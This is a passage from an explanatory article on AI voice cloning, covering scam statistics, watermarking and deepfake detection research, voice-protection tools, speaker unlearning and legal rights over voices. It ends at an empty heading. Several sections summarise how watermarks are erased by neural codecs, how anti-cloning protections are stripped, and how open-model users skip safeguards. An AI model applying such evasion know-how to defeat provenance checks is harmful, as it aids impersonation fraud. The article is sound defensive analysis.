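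McAfee's 2023 survey has also added to the alarm. One person in ten reported being targeted by a voice-cloning scam, and 77% of those said they had lost money. If those answers were accurate, 7.7% of people had already lost money to a cloned voice, equivalent to about 20 million adults in the United States. In all of 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in any form. Many victims never complain, and the survey covered several countries and more than one year, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 900 to one. Many respondents had probably encountered an ordinary scam and assumed the voice was cloned.

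### How much does cloning add to old frauds?

Scams in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble worked long before anyone could clone a voice. The caller sobs and begs the victim to hurry, and the victim guesses who it is and says the name. Strong emotion in a voice also makes it harder to tell even a familiar speaker from a stranger. A frightened grandparent may therefore mistake a stranger's crying for a grandson's, and a cloned voice would add little to such a call.

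The official figures are consistent with a modest effect so far. AI of any kind appeared in about 1% of losses to business email compromise. According to the FTC, losses to all types of fraud rose by about 25% in 2025, while losses to imposter scams rose by nearly 20%. If cloned voices were transforming impersonation, one might expect imposter scams to grow faster than other fraud. This is weak evidence, since investment fraud has grown quickly for separate reasons and victims often can't tell when they have heard a clone.

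Losses may be larger when AI is involved. The 135 cases of business email compromise that mentioned AI cost an average of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such cases. Criminals may save their best fakes for the richest targets, or companies may investigate large thefts more thoroughly and so discover the AI more often. With so few cases, one or two huge losses could also explain the difference. The FBI could learn more by asking every victim of impersonation whether they heard a voice they recognised, and whose.

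Cloning probably matters most when the victim is suspicious and wants proof, as at Arup, or when the voice belongs to a private person. A human impressionist could have recorded the Biden message, though it might have cost more than $150 and taken longer than 76 minutes. But impressionists learn the voices of presidents, and hardly any could imitate a particular teenager from Ohio. Cloning software can do so from a clip the teenager posted online.

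## Can cloned speech be marked, detected or prevented?

A consent check at sign-up doesn't stop someone from cloning a voice elsewhere. Engineers have tried four other safeguards: hiding a mark in synthetic speech, building software that recognises such speech, altering genuine recordings so that they clone badly, and making models unable to imitate particular people. All four work under some conditions, but a determined person can get round any of them.

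### A mark that nobody hears

A watermark is an inaudible signal added to synthetic speech so that software can recognise it later. Researchers often compare new watermarks with AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, developed at Meta and the French research institute Inria. It has two neural networks. The generator takes a recording, s, and produces a faint extra signal, δ, which the software adds to it:

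s_marked = s + δ

The detector takes any recording and estimates, for each of its 16,000 samples a second, the probability that the mark is present. Meta trained the two networks together on one-second clips:

1. The generator marks a clip. The software then picks five short stretches and, in most of them, puts back the original sound or inserts silence or other speech. The detector has to find where the mark stops and starts, which is useful if someone splices a few cloned words into a real recording.
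2. The software damages the clip with noise, echo, filtering or a change of speed, for example, so that the networks settle on a mark that survives such treatment.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and make the mark harder to hear.

If the detector gives a marked sample a probability p of being marked, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The penalty for audibility takes into account that a loud sound hides a quieter one at the same moment and in the same frequency range, so the mark can be stronger where the speech is loud. Listeners rated marked speech 77 out of 100 for quality and the untouched originals 80, a difference within the margin of error. The mark can also carry 16 bits that identify which version of a model produced the speech.

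The AudioSeal watermark survives ordinary compression very well, but it often fails when a neural codec, the kind of compressor VALL-E uses, rebuilds the sound. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) tested AudioSeal alongside WavMark, another watermark, and a new system that builds the mark into a codec. The table shows the percentage of marked clips that each detector recognised when its threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of unmarked clips.

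| Treatment of the clip | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
| MP3, 32 kilobits a second | 100 | 100 | 87.2 |
| Opus, 32 kilobits a second | 100 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Removal of frequencies above 4 kHz | 100 | 100 | 69.4 |
| Room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits a second | 62.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| Four other neural codecs | 0.9–2.2 | 0.2–2.2 | 62.6–83.6 |

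Those four codecs in effect erased both older marks, because a detector that flags 1% of marked clips and 1% of unmarked ones does no better than chance. This is probably because a neural codec rebuilds speech from a small set of codes, which leave little room for anything a listener can't hear. Juvela's system does better because its training passed the marked speech through two very low-bitrate codecs, which forced the mark into parts of the sound that such codecs keep. It lost some robustness to echo and filtering, and it recognised only 22% of marked clips after three neural codecs in a row.

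*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that its watermark, DeltaMark, was still recognisable in at least 96% of clips after a codec it had not trained on, compared with 55% to 91% for AudioSeal, depending on the setting. After a different unfamiliar codec, the figures were 7% for DeltaMark and 0% for AudioSeal.

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, expects that neural codecs may replace MP3 and Opus in online video and internet calls. Sending marked speech through these services could then erase the mark, even if the user isn't trying to remove it.

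### Marks on a telephone call

Telephone sound typically has 8,000 samples a second, so it carries no frequencies above 4 kHz. AudioSeal passed Juvela's test with those frequencies removed, but a real line also adds compression, delay and gaps. Live calls are also difficult because AudioSeal and competing systems process at least a second of sound at a time, and people notice delays of more than about a fifth of a second.

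*CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) watermarks genuine phone calls instead of synthetic speech, to prove that a call comes from a trusted contact's phone. The software hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. A few bits always arrive wrong, so longer messages are less likely to arrive intact. If 98% of bits are right, a 16-bit message arrives intact 0.98¹⁶ = 72% of the time. In the researchers' tests on clean speech, the figure was 67%.

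CallShield adds extra bits to each 128-bit message, making it 511 bits long, so the phone can correct up to 55 errors. At 25 bits a second, one message takes 20 seconds, and a complete check averages 63 seconds. CallShield succeeded 99% of the time on clean speech and more than 95% with common kinds of distortion. The researchers simulated the telephone line, so performance on real networks may differ.

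A watermark in a recording is good evidence that the speech came from a particular company's system. A recording without one could be human speech or a clone made with software that adds no watermark. Someone could also add a watermark to a genuine recording to discredit it.

### Software that looks for traces of synthesis

A detector can work without the cloning company's cooperation. It is a classifier that engineers train on real and synthetic speech, often starting from a large network already trained on speech. According to King, current detectors mostly pick up faint flaws in the waveform, not odd phrasing or a strange accent.

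Some detectors have learned flaws in the test recordings rather than signs of fake speech. In two collections from ASVspoof, a series of public tests for these detectors, genuine clips had longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, so a detector could score well by measuring silence.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy with its equal error rate (EER), as they do for speaker encoders. Suppose a detector scores 100 real clips and 100 clones. At a strict threshold, it flags 20 real clips and misses 2 clones. At a lenient one, it flags 2 real clips and misses 15 clones. At a threshold in between, it flags 6 real clips and misses 6 clones, so the two error rates are equal and the EER is 6%.

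*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest test in the series, which uses recordings from many more speakers and rooms than earlier tests and includes fakes designed to fool detectors. The best entry in 2024 had an equal error rate of 2.59%, compared with 29% for one of the organisers' baseline detectors.

Newer products do far better. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% for their company's detector on the same material. It made 521 errors on 680,774 recordings, many of which had passed through telephone or internet codecs. Four other commercial detectors scored between 0.38% and 0.79%. But the recordings have been public since the challenge, and King warns that public test material easily ends up in later models' training data.

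### Recordings from outside the laboratory

Many detectors perform much worse on speech unlike their training data. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a widely used detector that had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.21% on the 2019 ASVspoof test. Its EER rose to 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of deepfakes that people had circulated, together with genuine recordings.

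Even that figure overstates how well the detector would work in practice, because calculating an EER means choosing the threshold after seeing which recordings are fake, and a bank has to choose it in advance. When Zhou and Wang kept the threshold that had worked on the 2019 test, the detector let through only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech.

They also tried adjusting the threshold automatically, by assuming that the highest-scoring quarter of the new recordings was real and the lowest-scoring quarter fake. This cut rejections of genuine speech to 47%. On another collection, in which 96% of the clips were fake, the same adjustment made the detector accept everything. It could also fail at a bank, where the imbalance would be reversed and hardly any clips would be fake.

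A detector that works well on one set of real-life recordings can fail on another. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports a detector with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.03% on In-the-Wild and 31.9% on a Mandarin test. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a study in which eleven academic detectors had EERs between 40% and 50% on social-media deepfakes in 14 languages. Their own product had less than half the error of the best published detector on every test that allowed such a comparison, so those academic results don't show how well the best commercial software performs.

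Unfamiliar generators cause many of the errors in detection. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports an EER of 0.83% on speech from generators that a detector had trained on, and worse results on eight newer ones. Detectors can also fail when a familiar generator changes slightly. King describes an experiment in which some failed after researchers changed a generator's training data, or only its random seed, the number that sets its random choices when it produces speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that most detection research uses neutral, read speech, so there is little evidence about clones that laugh, whisper or sob, as a clone in a distress scam might.

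Cloned speech is even harder to detect on calls, because apps such as Zoom suppress noise and echo, compress the speech and fill in lost data, which can remove the faint flaws that detectors rely on. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played real and synthetic speech through seven calling and messaging platforms and recorded the output. Detectors trained on eight existing public collections had equal error rates (EERs) between 34% and 50% on the study's test material. Training on the researchers' own untransmitted clips gave an EER of 5.4% on untransmitted speech, but 13.8% on calls.

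The best method trained the detector on pairs of clips, one from before the call and one from after. It penalised the detector when its internal description of a speech sound, averaged over the length of that sound, differed between the two clips. This lowered the EER on calls to 6.8%. The comparison did not include the commercial detectors.

### Why most alarms can be false

In Selvarajan and colleagues' test on ASVspoof 5, a detector caught 99.94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.158% of the genuine recordings. If a bank used a detector with the same error rates on a million calls, and 100 of those calls used a cloned voice to commit fraud, it would catch practically all 100. It would also flag about 1,580 of the 999,900 genuine calls, so only about one alarm in 17 would be correct.

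In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, R the share of fakes that the detector catches and F the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here, the probability that a flagged call is fake is 0.0001 × 0.9994 / (0.0001 × 0.9994 + 0.9999 × 0.00158), or about 6%. Whenever genuine calls trigger more alarms than there are fake calls, most alarms will be false. With the 6.8% error that Xue and colleagues achieved on calls, the bank would get about 68,000 false alarms and miss seven of the frauds.

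The same detector is much more useful to a newspaper that checks only suspicious recordings. If half of them are fake, more than 99% of the alarms will be right, provided the detector's error rates are no higher on those recordings. For a bank, an alarm is a good enough reason to ask one more security question, but not to cut off the call.

### Spoiling a recording before anyone copies it

People who publish recordings of themselves can try to make the recordings useless for cloning. Protective software adds small changes that listeners barely notice but that cause the cloning model to misidentify the speaker, so the clone sounds like someone else. King describes one such method that made voice conversion much less effective, but says it is unclear whether any method can protect against every system.

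The protection can also be removed. *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that existing clean-up methods reduce the added changes but leave distortions that make the clone less accurate. It presents a method designed to do better. Anyone who saves a protected recording can wait for better software, and the publisher can't update the protection on that copy. The protection doesn't cover older recordings or videos that friends post. It may still deter someone who wants a quick clone and has plenty of other voices to choose from.

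### Models that cannot imitate chosen people

Speaker unlearning changes a cloning model so that it no longer imitates people who have opted out. Deleting their recordings from the training data isn't enough, because a zero-shot model can copy voices it wasn't trained on. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* describes further training for a model based on Meta's Voicebox, to make it read text clearly but in an unpredictable voice when given a recording of someone who has opted out. The paper measures how random that voice is, because a consistent substitute would reveal that the speaker had opted out.

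It is difficult to stop a model from cloning particular voices without making it worse at cloning others, because different voices share parameters. Those that help produce one woman's voice, for example, also help produce her sister's. Training has to steer the model away from the excluded voices while still rewarding it for copying others well, and this balance is likely to become harder as more people ask to be excluded.

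In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) avoid the retraining, which they describe as resource-intensive and limited to speakers in the training data. Their method, TruS, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and steers its internal values away from the listed person's identity while it generates speech. The technique is much like the one EmoSteer-TTS uses to add emotion, but TruS uses it to remove a speaker's identity. They report that TruS works for people the model never trained on and preserves the prosody and emotion of the speech.

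A company could also refuse any reference recording that resembles a listed voice, but it would have to decide how close a resemblance counts. On the audiobook recordings in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, about a quarter of the pairs of clips from the same person had a similarity below 0.57. A limit at that level would miss many clips of the listed person. A lower limit would start to block relatives and strangers who sound like the listed person, and one of them might be a patient trying to bank a voice before surgery. Any such list also requires people to give the company a recording of their voice, and the people who want to be listed are those who least want it to have one.

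### What open models change

Many cloning models are free to download, and whoever runs one decides which safeguards to keep. A user can skip the steps that add a watermark and steer the output away from listed voices, and may never see a consent check. Laws may require cloned speech to be marked, but a program on a home computer can't make its user comply.

Developers can make a safeguard harder to leave out by building it into the model. In Juvela's system, the part of the codec that turns codes into sound adds the mark, so speech from a model that uses this codec would carry the mark automatically. But Juvela kept the codes compatible with the original codec so that existing models could use the new version without retraining, and the same compatibility should let a user put an unmarked version back. A model that has been made to unlearn a person's voice has a similar weakness, because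 further training on that person's recordings could teach it the voice again.

Publishing a detector lets anyone check a recording for marks, but it also helps attackers evade detection. In San Roman and colleagues' experiments, attackers who had the detector could make it fail on most marked clips without much harm to the sound, while attackers without it had to damage the audio noticeably. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the training code but keeping the detector secret. A journalist who wants to check a recording would then have to send it to the company that holds the detector and trust the answer.

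Withholding a single model achieves little now. Meta kept Voicebox private because of the risk of misuse, but King points out that plenty of other code is available, and estimates that a computer science student could make the small changes that defeat some detectors. Training an altered model from scratch would cost a few thousand dollars. Commercial services are easier to police, because developers can train detectors on their speech. Open models also give developers unlimited training examples, but only from the published versions.

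Watermarks and blocks on cloning certain voices mainly restrain people who use a well-run service, probably including many casual impostors. The voice in the 2024 call imitating President Biden was generated with a commercial service, so a watermark might have helped to trace it.

### Callers whose everyday voice is a clone

A good detector will flag a person with motor neurone disease every time they phone a bank through a communication device. The speech is synthetic, so this isn't an error in the usual sense, and better detectors make the problem worse. The 1,580 false alarms in the example, by contrast, fall on different customers from month to month.

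Published research does not appear to have measured how often banks or telephone companies turn such callers away. The risk is greatest when a telephone network blocks calls automatically, because the caller may never reach anyone they could explain to. People with slurred speech who use their own voices might also have trouble. Some detectors are trained only on genuine speech and flag anything that doesn't resemble it, so if the training examples all come from typical speakers, they may flag an unusual voice too. Researchers could test this quite easily with existing recordings of dysarthric speech.

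Some ways of proving that a call is genuine would shut out people who speak through a device with a cloned voice. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the caller's phone to emit tones at 20 kHz and slightly above, which few people can hear. The phone picks up the echoes from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks, and combines them with the speech into a watermark. The other person's phone checks that the movements match the words. This defends against someone who plays a clone into the microphone, but a person who speaks through a device does the same, and may not be able to move their mouth at all.

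CallShield doesn't have this drawback in principle. It checks whether the phone holds a secret that the two sides exchanged earlier, so it shouldn't matter whether the voice comes from a throat or a loudspeaker. However, the researchers tested it only on ordinary conversation.

Banks can follow the same principle without new technology. A customer could register as the user of a synthetic voice and confirm their identity through the bank's app or with a code. The bank should not exempt the account from checks, because a criminal with a clone would target it. It also should not use the customer's voice as a password, since anyone with a recording may be able to make the same clone. Staff need to know that long silences are normal while the customer types.

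### Calling back and agreeing on a password

The most dependable defences against an impostor on the telephone work even when nobody can hear that the voice is cloned. If a relative calls in distress or a manager asks for an urgent payment, the person who answers can hang up and ring a number they already have. The number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, as the Biden call showed. American telephone companies now attach digital signatures to many calls, but Rabhi and colleagues note that these verify the company that the call came through, not the person speaking.

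Calling the person back on their usual number works however good the clone is, because it reaches the real person. If they don't answer, another relative or colleague may know where they are. The finance employee at Arup had doubts about the original message, and calling the chief financial officer's usual number would have been a better check than joining a video meeting that the fraudsters had arranged. A company can require this call for every large payment, so that a junior employee can check without accusing the boss of being a fake.

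Families can also agree on a password. They should choose it in person, and it should be something nobody could find online. But anyone who hears it once can use it again. CallShield solves this by having the receiving phone send a new random number on every call. The caller's phone combines that number with the shared secret and returns the result, which the receiving phone checks by doing the same calculation. A recording of an earlier answer therefore won't work on a new call, and the secret itself is never transmitted. People can get some of the same benefit by asking about a different shared memory each time.

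A frightened grandparent may forget to ask for the password or call back, and fraudulent callers say there is no time to make this more likely. Practising helps, as does agreeing beforehand that nobody in the family will be offended if a relative questions them or calls back to check. A relative who speaks through a device can store the password on one of its buttons.

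## Who has a legal right over a voice?

In most countries, nobody owns a voice the way a publisher owns a recording. When someone clones a voice without permission, the speaker has to rely on several laws, mostly written for other purposes. The outcome depends on where the speaker lives, how the clone is used and sometimes how famous the speaker is.

### What copyright leaves out

Copyright in a sound recording protects the sounds on it. In the United States, only the owner may copy, remix or distribute those sounds, but federal law expressly permits a new recording of other sounds, even if they closely imitate the original. Federal judge J. Paul Oetken explained in *Opinion and Order* (2025) that a voice is too abstract for copyright, which covers the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves.

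An advertiser who plays ten seconds of an audiobook without permission copies the recording. If the advertiser instead clones the narrator's voice to read a new slogan, the finished advertisement contains none of the recording's sounds. Making the clone usually involves copying the recording onto a computer, but whether that infringes copyright is disputed. Even if it does, the narrator may have no claim, because the publisher often owns the recording.

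Other areas of law partly fill this gap. The right of publicity, an American term, is the right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Personality rights, the usual term in much of Europe and Asia, also protect dignity and privacy.

| Area of law | What it can stop | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying a recording | New speech in the same voice |
| Publicity and personality rights | Using a recognisable voice without consent, especially to sell something | Many private or non-commercial uses |
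| Data protection | An organisation's unjustified use of someone's recordings | Cloning by a private person at home |
| Contract | Breaking a promise about how a recording will be used | Anyone who made no promise |
| Consumer law | Misleading customers | Harm to the speaker when no customer was misled |
| Criminal fraud | Lying for gain | Humiliating or replacing the speaker |

### Two voice actors against Lovo

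Most of these laws came up in one American case. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In 2020 an anonymous customer paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised to use the recordings only for internal, academic research. Another customer had contacted Sage in 2019 and paid her $400 to record what they called test scripts for radio advertisements, saying the recordings would not be heard publicly. According to the actors, the customers were an employee and a co-founder of Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voice-overs by subscription.

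In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They found that Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played investors Sage's real and cloned voices side by side. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices. The actors disputed this and sued in May 2024.

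Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and decides only whether the law would offer them a remedy. Oetken ruled on the main claims in July 2025:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages set out the price and the limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | Commercial use of a living person's voice requires written consent, even if the voice is a clone |
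| New York consumer law | Survived in part | Lovo promised its customers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo used part of the recording to promote itself |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | New speech in a similar voice does not copy the recording |
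| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were what the actors sold, not a brand showing who sold it |

The ruling on the Civil Rights Law matters most to people outside the case. Lovo argued that because New York has a separate provision on digital replicas of the dead, the older law could not cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as someone's portrait, and he found no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. The invented names made no difference, since the actors had plausibly claimed that people could recognise the voices.

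Claims under this law normally expire a year after first publication, and Lovo had published the clones more than a year before the suit. But republishing material restarts the year. Oetken thought this could apply because a clone, unlike an old photograph, keeps producing new recordings.

The contract claim survived partly because both actors had asked in writing what the recordings were for. Lovo objected that the messages did not identify everyone involved, but Judge Oetken held that the screen names of Lovo's agents were enough. Fiverr's standard terms also excluded commercials unless the buyer paid extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid extra.

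The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss the new version of the training claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *lerhman v lovo*. Before the hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing on 27 May automatically halted lawsuits against the company. Oetken then formally paused the case and postponed all its deadlines, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

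Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities evidently don't include much for the lawsuit, in which Lehrman and Sage wanted to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission. If that group is large, each member would get little even if they shared all the assets. The case stopped before any court had decided whether Lovo broke the law. Other judges may find Oetken's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

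### American laws written with clones in mind

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in effect since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice, including any simulation that listeners can readily identify as theirs. The individual can also sue anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. A general cloning service could argue that its primary purpose is to clone voices with permission.

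California passed two laws in 2024. The first makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was agreed without a lawyer or union negotiating for the performer. The second requires permission from a dead performer's heirs for many uses of a replica in films and sound recordings. New York adopted a similar contract rule, which took effect in 2025. These contract rules would help a narrator who signed a vague release, but not someone whose voice a stranger copied from a video.

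In February 2024, soon after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on telephone calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before they use one in a robocall, but the ruling gives no new right to the person whose voice they imitate.

The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance. It would also require online platforms to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. Without such a law, speakers depend on state laws that differ widely.

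Illinois's biometric privacy law requires companies to get written permission before they collect a voiceprint, a measurement of someone's voice that can identify them. Journalists and podcasters sued Nvidia under this law in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). They accuse it of taking voiceprints from public recordings to build voice products. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices, and that both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits.

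The design of a cloning system could affect legal cases about collecting voiceprints. A speaker embedding is much like a voiceprint, especially if engineers trained the encoder to tell people apart. VALL-E doesn't use a speaker embedding, so it would be harder to identify a voiceprint that its developers had collected.

### Europe: personal data, labels and Lara Croft

Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use it. Stricter rules apply when a company processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely. These rules cover a bank that recognises customers by their voices, and probably also a cloning company that compares a consent statement with a voice sample to check that they come from the same person.

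An embedding used only to control how a model sounds has a different purpose, even if it contains the same numbers. It would still be personal data, but the stricter rules might not apply. This is an odd result for the speaker, because a leaked embedding could be just as useful to an impostor whatever the company intended it for.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide speech-generating systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations that use such a system to make a deepfake, which includes a realistic imitation of a real person, must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a less obtrusive notice is enough. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers with systems already on the market until February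 2027 to add the machine-readable marks.

The disclosure duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so a patient who talks to relatives through a clone doesn't have to disclose it. Article 50 also doesn't require the speaker's consent, so a company could label a clone correctly and still violate the speaker's rights under other laws.

Denmark chose a more direct approach, a right to control realistic imitations of one's own face, body and voice. *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (The News International, 2026) reports that the country has passed this law and that people can demand removal and compensation. Caulfield's *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices*, a British petition from the same year, still describes the Danish measures as proposals, so their status is less certain than the report suggests.

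The actor Françoise Cadol has been the French voice of Lara Croft, the heroine of the *Tomb Raider* video games, since 1996. In summer 2025, a new compilation of three older games contained lines in Cadol's voice that she had never recorded. Mouron (2026) recounts in *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle* that the publisher had generated them with AI without consulting her. Cadol demanded that the publisher stop, and it removed the lines.

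The dispute ended without a court ruling. French performers have rights over their recorded performances, but those rights do not cover the voice itself. A separate personal right can protect a voice if people connect it with its owner. Mouron points out that this is harder to show for a voice than for a face, and in Cadol's case the French public associates the voice with a fictional character. If a court required listeners to know her name, an actor heard by millions could have less protection than a minor television presenter.

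### Rulings in India and China

In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the Indian singer Arijit Singh an interim order against websites and others that offered AI imitations of his voice. The court reasoned that providing tools that turn any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's personality rights. An interim order offers protection while a case continues and is not a final decision. The reasoning also relied heavily on Singh's fame, so it helps an unknown singer less.

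A Chinese case from the same year is more useful to people who are not famous. A voice artist surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright. The company gave some of the recordings to a software firm, which turned them into a synthetic voice that other businesses could use. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court held that Yin's right to their voice extended to the synthetic version because listeners could still connect it with Yin through its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others clone the voice. The court awarded 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

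China's civil code applies its rules on portraits to voices as well, which makes this result easier to reach than it would be under copyright alone. Under the ruling, an audiobook narrator who allows a recording to be sold has not also agreed to have their voice cloned, a question that many contracts leave open.

### The British campaigns of 2026

The United Kingdom has no general right over a voice. In August 2026 more than 80 performers, including the actors Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, signed an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a campaign called Save Our Voices. Save Our Voices Now (2026) makes three demands:

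1. Everyone should have a statutory right to own their voice as personal intellectual property.
2. AI developers should have to prove that a speaker consented, instead of the speaker having to prove the opposite.
3. People should be able to enforce the right in British courts against any platform that serves users in the UK, wherever the platform is based.

The campaign's petition on Parliament's website gained 10,952 signatures, enough to require a government reply but far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate. The government answered that intellectual property, data protection, criminal and online safety laws already give some protection. It conceded that these laws generally apply because of what someone does with a replica or the harm it causes, not simply because someone copied a voice without permission. It promised a consultation before the end of 2026 on whether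 to do more.

Ministers are wary of using copyright to solve the problem. ACID's *From the Newsdesk* reproduces a reply to another petition, in which the government said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work for the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. A separate right over the voice might be easier to pass, because it would not have to settle the larger argument about training AI on copyrighted works.

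In November the actors' union Equity wrote to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to ask that everyone, not only performers, be given "personality rights" covering voice, likeness, mannerisms and movements. In the letter, published on Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, Equity claims that there are currently no protections, which is an exaggeration given the laws the government listed. More than 6,000 people, including Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen, have signed the letter, according to *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026). *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (Noizii, 2026) reports that the intellectual property expert Hayleigh Bosher then started another petition for these rights.

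Save Our Voices' second demand would probably make the most practical difference. A speaker can't inspect a company's software, and Lehrman and Sage's first training claim failed because they hadn't explained how the training worked. The company knows which recordings it used and should be able to show who agreed to their use. The third demand would help against foreign companies with customers or money in Britain, but not against someone who runs an open model at home.

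### Should a person be able to sell their voice?

Save Our Voices asks for voices to be protected as intellectual property, while Equity asks for personality rights. The two campaigns overlap, but these terms can lead to very different laws. An owner can usually sell property outright, and heirs can inherit it. A personality right normally stays with the person, who can permit particular uses but can't transfer the right itself.

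Tennessee treats the right over a voice as property that people can freely sell, license and leave to their heirs. This gives performers something to bargain with, because a studio can pay more if it knows that nobody will withdraw permission halfway through a production. It also lets a singer's family stop advertisers from using the voice after the singer dies.

But people often sell rights when they are young, short of money or unable to foresee a new technology. Oetken discusses two American cases that show the danger for names and likenesses. In one, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to a society he founded, which later won claims against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business. In the other, a court ordered an influencer to give control of her social media accounts to a company that had bought trademark rights in her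 name, though an appeals court overturned part of that decision. If people could sell their voices outright, a buyer might similarly stop a narrator from licensing a clone of their own voice. If the buyer later went bankrupt, a trustee might sell the voice to a stranger.

French legal tradition is more hostile to such sales. Mouron quotes the legal scholar René Savatier, who accepted that performers could object to dishonest imitation but held that a person cannot become part of anyone's assets.

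The NO FAKES bill combines the two approaches. People could not sell the right during their lifetime, and an adult's licence could last at most ten years. After death, heirs could own and transfer the right. The ten-year limit would protect a narrator from signing away their voice for a whole career, but it could harm someone who speaks through a donor's voice. A child who received such a voice at six might need a new licence at 16, and the donor could refuse. A right that people can license but not sell seems the best basis for a law, with an exception for the permanent permissions that Preece and colleagues suggest for communication aids.

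A right over voices must still allow other people to speak, report and joke. New York's law does not apply to newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, and Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill make exceptions for news, criticism and parody. A broadcaster has to be able to play a fake recording of a politician to expose it. Parody is harder to separate from deception, because a clip that was obviously a joke on a comedy programme may fool people when someone reposts it without the context. Requiring a label helps, because fraud depends on the audience believing the voice is real and most parodies do not.

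Impressionists can usually imitate famous voices on stage without permission, but advertisers have less freedom. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the singer Bette Midler had refused to sing in a car advertisement, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate the singer's rights. The same principle applies to clones, but it protects only people whose voices are widely known.

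People who naturally sound alike present a harder problem. Oetken imagines a new actor whose voice happens to resemble Lehrman's or Sage's. If resemblance alone were enough to sue, the established actor could sue the newcomer for speaking normally. Speaker similarity scores are too unreliable to settle such a dispute.

A better test is whether the company used the person's recordings or set out to imitate them. The first part protects people who naturally sound like someone else, and the second prevents a company from avoiding the law by hiring a sound-alike. Intent is often hard to prove. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson complained that "Sky", a voice in OpenAI's ChatGPT, sounded like her after she had declined to provide a voice. OpenAI said that Sky was another actor's natural voice, and withdrew it. A ban based on resemblance alone could have deprived that actor of work even if OpenAI was telling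 the truth.

### What an ordinary person can enforce

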